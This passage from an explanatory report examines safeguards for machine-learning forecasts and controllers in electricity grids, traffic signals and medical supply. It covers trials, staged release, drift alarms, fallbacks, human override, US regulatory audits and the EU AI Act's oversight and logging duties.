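| Fallback | Main system judged unreliable | Staff or software | ERCOT, December 2022 | Avoided a holiday fault, still too low |
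| Conservative operations | Severe weather in the forecast | Grid operator | PJM, January 2026 | Fewer fuel-related outages, for several reasons |
| Override | A forecast or plan looks wrong | Dispatchers | PJM, December 2022 | One adjustment helped, the next did harm |
| Review after the event | A failure or near miss | Operator or regulator | CAISO, August 2020 | Faulty rule removed within three weeks |

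### Trials and staged release

In a trial, the new model makes forecasts every day while the optimiser keeps using the old model's, and staff compare both with the outcome. Nobody acts on the new forecasts, so their mistakes do no harm, but the trial also can't show what happens once people do act on them. A model that would cut a clinic's deliveries after every stock-out could look harmless, because the clinic would still receive deliveries based on the old forecasts.

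A trial can show fairly quickly whether a new model is more accurate on ordinary days. Suppose its daily error is 0.2 percentage points smaller on average, and the daily difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the days are independent, the average difference after 100 days has a standard error of 0.1, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing the model in severe storms takes far longer. If one winter in five has a severe storm, a one-winter trial has an 80% chance of including none.

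According to the American Public Power Association's summary of a NERC white paper, research and new products for machine learning in real-time grid operations have surged while the grid is becoming more complex.

A model that performs well in a trial may still never be used. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of PJM employees who volunteered to explore machine learning alongside their normal jobs. They tested forecasts of net interchange, the power that flows between PJM and its neighbours. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, performed exceptionally well for some of the connections, and PJM planned to use it. But the team had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model, so PJM ended the project. This was probably the right decision, because a decline in accuracy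 could have gone unnoticed.

After a trial, an operator can release the system in one area first, as Sierra Leone did with five districts. A demand forecast for a whole grid can't start in one town, but it can start with a small weight v:

forecast used = (1 − v) · old forecast + v · new forecast.

When the new model's weight v is 0.1, an extra error of 10 GW in that model shifts the combined result by only 1 GW. Staff can raise v as they gain confidence. But their confidence depends on the weather that occurs during the release, and v may reach 1 before the first severe storm.

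### Disagreement between forecasts

Averaging several models doesn't help much if all of them are wrong in the same direction, but disagreement between them can still be a useful warning. In the earlier example of a morning at 0 °F (−18 °C), the forecasts of the straight-line model and the decision tree differed by 8 GW, but they would nearly agree on mornings that resemble the training data. The operator would see such a gap before the cold arrived and could treat it as a reason to call in a forecaster and add reserve.

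Comparing models' forecasts can reveal errors only if the models fail in different ways. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that forecast how much energy will be stored in the grid's batteries and how much electricity large flexible customers will use. The forecasts are updated hourly, extend up to a week ahead and average the results of seven models. Six of the seven normally consist of decision trees, which can't extrapolate beyond their training data, so they could agree closely on a record-breaking day and all be wrong.

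ERCOT also uses a neural network to provide an additional forecast in some extreme weather. A neural network is more likely to disagree usefully with the existing tree-based models than another tree-based model would be, although it has just as few extreme days to learn from.

### Alarms for errors and unfamiliar inputs

A drift alarm compares recent forecasts with outcomes. One common design keeps a running total of the errors above an acceptable level. If e is the size of today's error in per cent, k the acceptable error and S the total, then

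S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + e − k),

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h.

Suppose PJM had applied this alarm to its peak forecasts in January 2026, with k = 3 and h = 5. The errors of 3.56% on 12 January and 4.07% on 20 January would each have raised the total to about 1 at most, and it would have returned to zero on the ordinary days that followed. The 7.65% error on 27 January would have raised it to 4.65, and the 5.41% error on 28 January to 7.06. The alarm would have sounded on 28 January, five days after PJM committed gas plants for the weekend. With h = 4, it would have sounded a day earlier, which was still too late. A lower limit would produce more false alarms, and the alarm would still come too late because it can only sound after at least one bad forecast.

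The same alarm works well for a lasting change in demand. According to Walter and colleagues, PJM's weekday peak demand fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020 because of the pandemic. A model that kept forecasting the old level would have overestimated demand by about 12%, enough to set off the alarm on the first day. A retrained model could then have helped for weeks.

Deciding how to respond to an alarm can be hard. Walter and colleagues note that a model's accuracy may decline gradually, without a clear point at which staff should retrain it or switch to a backup. They add that alarms and dashboards help only if somebody has the time and resources to respond.

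In two projects, PJM could detect anomalies but had trouble acting on them. After a trading company defaulted, staff built dashboards to detect unusual bids in one of PJM's financial markets. The volunteers who monitored the dashboards weren't always available, and drift in the market data made some displays inaccurate. An unusual bid was not necessarily harmful, and PJM had no procedure for what to do next. In the other project, software analysed electricity demand at individual points on the grid. Staff could see anomalies appear as a storm moved across an area, but they could not tell from this how to respond, and PJM discontinued the work. An alarm would be more useful with written instructions for responding, such as which forecast to use and how much reserve to add.

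Monitoring can also cover the optimiser's input data. ERCOT found that most anomalies in its real-time prices came from wrong inputs to the dispatch software. In 2025 it still used a rule-based check, and said that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. The software runs about every five minutes, or more than 50,000 times in that period. ERCOT is developing a replacement for the check that combines statistical tests with learned models, and reports faster detection and diagnosis in early results.

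One of those tests, the z-score, measures how many standard deviations a price is from the average. If recent prices average $30 with a standard deviation of $10, a price of $100 has a z-score of 7. Prices above $4,400 during Winter Storm Elliott would have set off an alarm based on this test whether or not any input was wrong, so staff would still have had to find the cause. The test can also miss errors in small samples, because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Among ten prices, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from their average, so an alarm set at a z-score of 3 would never go off.

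An alarm on the forecasting model's inputs can sound before a storm arrives. It might compare the temperature expected in three days with the coldest day in the training data. This alarm would probably have warned PJM before Winter Storm Elliott. It would not have detected the effect of school closures during Winter Storm Fern, because the closures were not an input to the model.

If an alarm goes off whenever an input falls outside its recorded range, adding inputs makes false alarms more frequent. If a model has 50 unrelated inputs and 1,095 days of records, each input has a 2 in 1,096 chance of reaching a new high or low the next day, even if nothing has changed. The chance that at least one input does is about 9%, so staff would get a false alarm about every 11 or 12 days. Checking each input separately also misses unusual combinations, such as an unusually cold Christmas when other days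 in the records were just as cold.

### The conflict monitor in a traffic cabinet

At a typical US junction with traffic lights, the roadside cabinet contains a controller, which determines which signals are green, and a separate device called a conflict monitor, which measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. Technicians specify which traffic movements may have green at the same time, usually through a removable card in the monitor. If conflicting greens stay on for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and makes all the signals flash. They normally keep flashing until a technician finds the fault and resets the equipment.

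The monitor's main strength is that it doesn't depend on the controller's software, training data or traffic forecast. Because it measures actual voltages, it can detect a wiring fault as well as a bad command. Even if a learned controller behaved absurdly in an evacuation, it couldn't hold two conflicting greens for long, provided the monitor's card was correct.

But the monitor checks only that the signals are safe. If a broken detector reports an empty road and the controller keeps giving that road too little green time, the monitor does nothing because no lights conflict. In simulations by Rodrigues and Azevedo, failures of this kind made traffic slower under one learned controller than under a fixed-time plan. Flashing signals also slow traffic, since drivers who must stop and take turns get through a busy junction much more slowly than drivers with a green light.

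On the grid, protective relays do a similar job by disconnecting equipment that carries a dangerous current. They too act within a fraction of a second and without a demand forecast. But each relay protects only its own equipment, and disconnecting one line can overload others.

### When to switch to a fallback

Traffic engineers can store time-of-day plans in a junction's local controller for use when the central system fails. The controller can run such a plan by itself if, for example, the junction loses its connection to SCATS. A lost connection is an easy trigger to detect, but it is harder to recognise when a system still works but produces poor results.

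Suppose a main forecast has an average error of 2% when it works and 8% when it has a fault, while the backup's error is always 4%. If q is the probability of a fault, the operator should switch when

8q + 2(1 − q) > 4, so q > 1/3.

The operator should therefore switch well before it is certain of a fault. If the backup's error were 7%, q would have to exceed 5/6, so a better backup allows an earlier switch. This rule assumes that harm is proportional to error. If forecasting too low does more harm than forecasting too high, the operator should compare expected harm instead.

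ERCOT's staff had an unusually clear reason to switch to their backup in December 2022, because the main forecasts were obviously too low. Backups often have weaknesses too. A fixed-time signal plan may be based on old traffic counts, and even an up-to-date plan can suit an emergency poorly. During a wildfire evacuation at five in the afternoon, a plan made for the evening rush may give the longest green to drivers heading towards the fire.

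### Conservative operations and the cold-weather standard

Grid operators can also take precautions when they don't trust any forecast. Under what the industry calls conservative operations, they may recall equipment from maintenance, start plants early or limit power flows so that the grid can survive more failures at once. Severe weather or doubt about fuel supplies typically triggers these measures. Operators only need to know that conditions may be unusual, which is much easier than forecasting demand accurately.

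PJM's early scheduling of gas plants before Winter Storm Fern was this kind of precaution, but its effect is hard to separate from that of steadier gas production. Such precautions are expensive, and operators can't repeat them indefinitely. A plant that keeps postponing maintenance to stay available may become more likely to fail during a storm.

NERC's operations planning standard, TOP-002-5, makes some of this preparation compulsory. Since October 2024, it has required each balancing authority (the organisation that matches supply and demand in an area) to have a process for extreme cold. The process must include methods for identifying a period of extreme cold, setting an adequate reserve and producing an hourly forecast five days ahead. The reserve method must account for how power plants performed in earlier cold periods. This addresses a problem PJM had during Winter Storm Elliott,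 when far more plants failed than it had expected.

The standard requires operators to have methods but lets them choose which ones, and it doesn't set a maximum forecast error. It was already in force when PJM's forecast for 27 January 2026, made five days ahead, was 8% too high. A five-day forecast gives operators time to start slow plants and buy fuel, but complying with the standard doesn't ensure that the forecast is accurate. The new process covers only cold weather, so it would not apply to a heatwave like the one that preceded California's blackouts.

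### Approval, override and explanation

Walter and colleagues argue that the grid still needs human judgement because situations can arise that no model was trained on. Their example is a 2022 derecho, a long-lived band of violent thunderstorms. The grid operator PJM faced 16 transmission outages, 10 further possible failures to guard against and several overloaded parts of the grid, but its tools were designed to handle one of each. PJM told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers to prevent cascading failures.

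PJM researchers later designed a method for such cases. An optimiser calculates how much demand to disconnect so that all the limits hold, and a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, generates alternative sets of local power lines to switch off. The tests succeeded, but PJM concluded in internal discussion that, if it adopted the method, an operator would have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a utility.

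That check seems practical, because verifying such a plan is easier than finding one. The operator could simulate the grid with the chosen lines switched off and see whether it survived each of the 10 possible failures. But if a seventeenth outage was missing from the software's data, both the plan and the simulation could be wrong. The operator would need independent information, such as from a call to the utility's control room.

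Human judgement is not necessarily more accurate than software. PJM employees read maintenance tickets to find out when new transmission equipment will go live, a process that Walter and colleagues call error-prone and time-consuming. Researchers tested several algorithms for the task, and XGBoost gave the best balance between false alarms and missed cases. But each company wrote its tickets differently, and preparing the text was too complex for daily use, so PJM kept the manual process.

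Operators could measure whether manual adjustments to a forecast improve it. If y is actual demand, the gain from an adjustment is

|y − original forecast| − |y − adjusted forecast|.

By this measure, PJM's two adjustments during Winter Storm Elliott almost cancelled out, with a gain of about 2,400 MW on the first day and a loss of about 2,300 MW on the second. Two cases prove little, but an operator that recorded every adjustment for several years could learn whether its staff's adjustments work better for storms than for holidays.

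ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its results, and hopes that explainable AI techniques will help. One of these, SHAP, splits a forecast into the contributions of its inputs. In the earlier Texas example, SHAP would show a holiday effect of −8 GW in the 62 GW forecast, and staff who expected −4 GW could spot the double counting. SHAP would be less helpful on a record-cold morning, when it might show that the temperature had raised the forecast by a reasonable-looking amount without revealing that demand climbs more steeply in such cold.

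Staff also need to understand the results of these techniques. ERCOT says it has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems and that few employees are prepared to develop machine-learning tools. It also describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access. Both problems make a model's output harder to review, whoever built the model.

ERCOT's list of possible future uses includes a tool that would warn operators when the weather makes large forecast errors more likely, and another that would predict power plant failures. Either could have been useful during Winter Storm Elliott. ERCOT also suggests that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could recommend actions in emergencies, such as which demand to disconnect, but it warns that these models are probabilistic, which limits their reliability in critical applications. ERCOT describes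 its assessment of potential uses as preliminary.

### Reconstructing what the system did

Investigators of a failure need to know which data the system used, which version of the model was running, what it recommended, what staff changed and what happened in the end. CAISO had enough records to trace the exports in its August 2020 schedules to one step in the software. If an operator overwrites old weather forecasts each hour, investigators may be unable to tell whether the weather forecast or the demand model was at fault.

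Some utilities may lack such records for their AI systems. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, so we can't use it to estimate how many utilities have the problem. Wilden also reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are limiting wider use of AI in the industry.

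Regulators have begun to ask utilities for this information. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reported that the state's Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI use by electricity, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, each utility had 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies and procedures. The commission will compare those procedures with common frameworks for managing AI.

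According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), utilities must then report twice a year, and the commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs. Officials called the programme one of the first of its kind in the country. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, acknowledged that some uses of AI may bring net benefits to New Yorkers.

The order defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition appears broad enough to include an ordinary demand-forecasting model as well as a chatbot. The commission's list of risks also includes misconfiguration, which resembles the holiday fault in Texas, and "functional brittleness", which could describe a model that fails outside its training data.

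The audit may still miss some of the most important forecasts, because the order is addressed to utilities, while a separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, runs the state's high-voltage grid and wholesale market under federal regulation. An inventory shows which safeguards are documented. To learn whether they work, the commission would have to ask how often each alarm sounded, what staff did about it and whether the result improved.

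*Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, October 2026) reported that Connecticut's attorney general and a consumer advocate had asked for an extensive review of whether utilities use AI to help manage electricity, gas and water systems. The review would cover how much human oversight each AI system has and the role of outside vendors, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

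### What the EU AI Act requires

The list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

It is less clear whether a demand forecast counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a forecast used for unit commitment. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. A grid operator needs a demand forecast to schedule its plants, so this narrower reading might exclude the forecast. It would include an AI version of the conflict monitor, but perhaps not the learned controller that the monitor checks.

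The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life and test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The system must be able to cope with errors and faults, and the Act suggests backup plans as one option. If the system continues to learn in use, the provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs distort later inputs, such as when low deliveries to a clinic lead to even lower forecasts.

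The Act's rules on human oversight also address problems from earlier cases. Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. These rules give overseers the means to intervene but can't guarantee that they will notice a bad output, or override it if they do.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months could be too short for this kind of system, because a utility that kept its logs only that long could delete its records of a January storm in July, before it tested its models for the next winter.

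These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, so it is too early to judge their effect. They also wouldn't have applied to every failure discussed so far. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, which appears to describe both Stanford's vaccine formula and the step that kept exports in California's schedule.

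### Equivalents in medical supply

Medical supply has safeguards similar to some of these. Sierra Leone released its allocation system in stages and let pharmacists and managers change the results. Hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, can fall back on urgent platelet orders, although this would fail if the whole region ran short. There appears to be no published account of a working system that orders medical supplies from a learned forecast and has a drift alarm or an automatic switch to a simpler method.

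An alarm based on forecast error, like those used in the electricity industry, could miss the most serious failure in medical supply. In the earlier example of a clinic with repeated stock-outs, such an alarm would eventually stop sounding because recorded use came to match the forecast. An alarm based on how often the shelves are empty would work better, since that clinic finished every month with no stock.

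The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention ordering or distributing medical supplies. It includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that public authorities use to decide whether a person is eligible for healthcare, but neither category covers software that decides how much stock a clinic receives. AI in medical devices can be high-risk under separate provisions, but software that only manages stock would not normally count as a medical device. The Omnibus postponed those provisions to August 2028.
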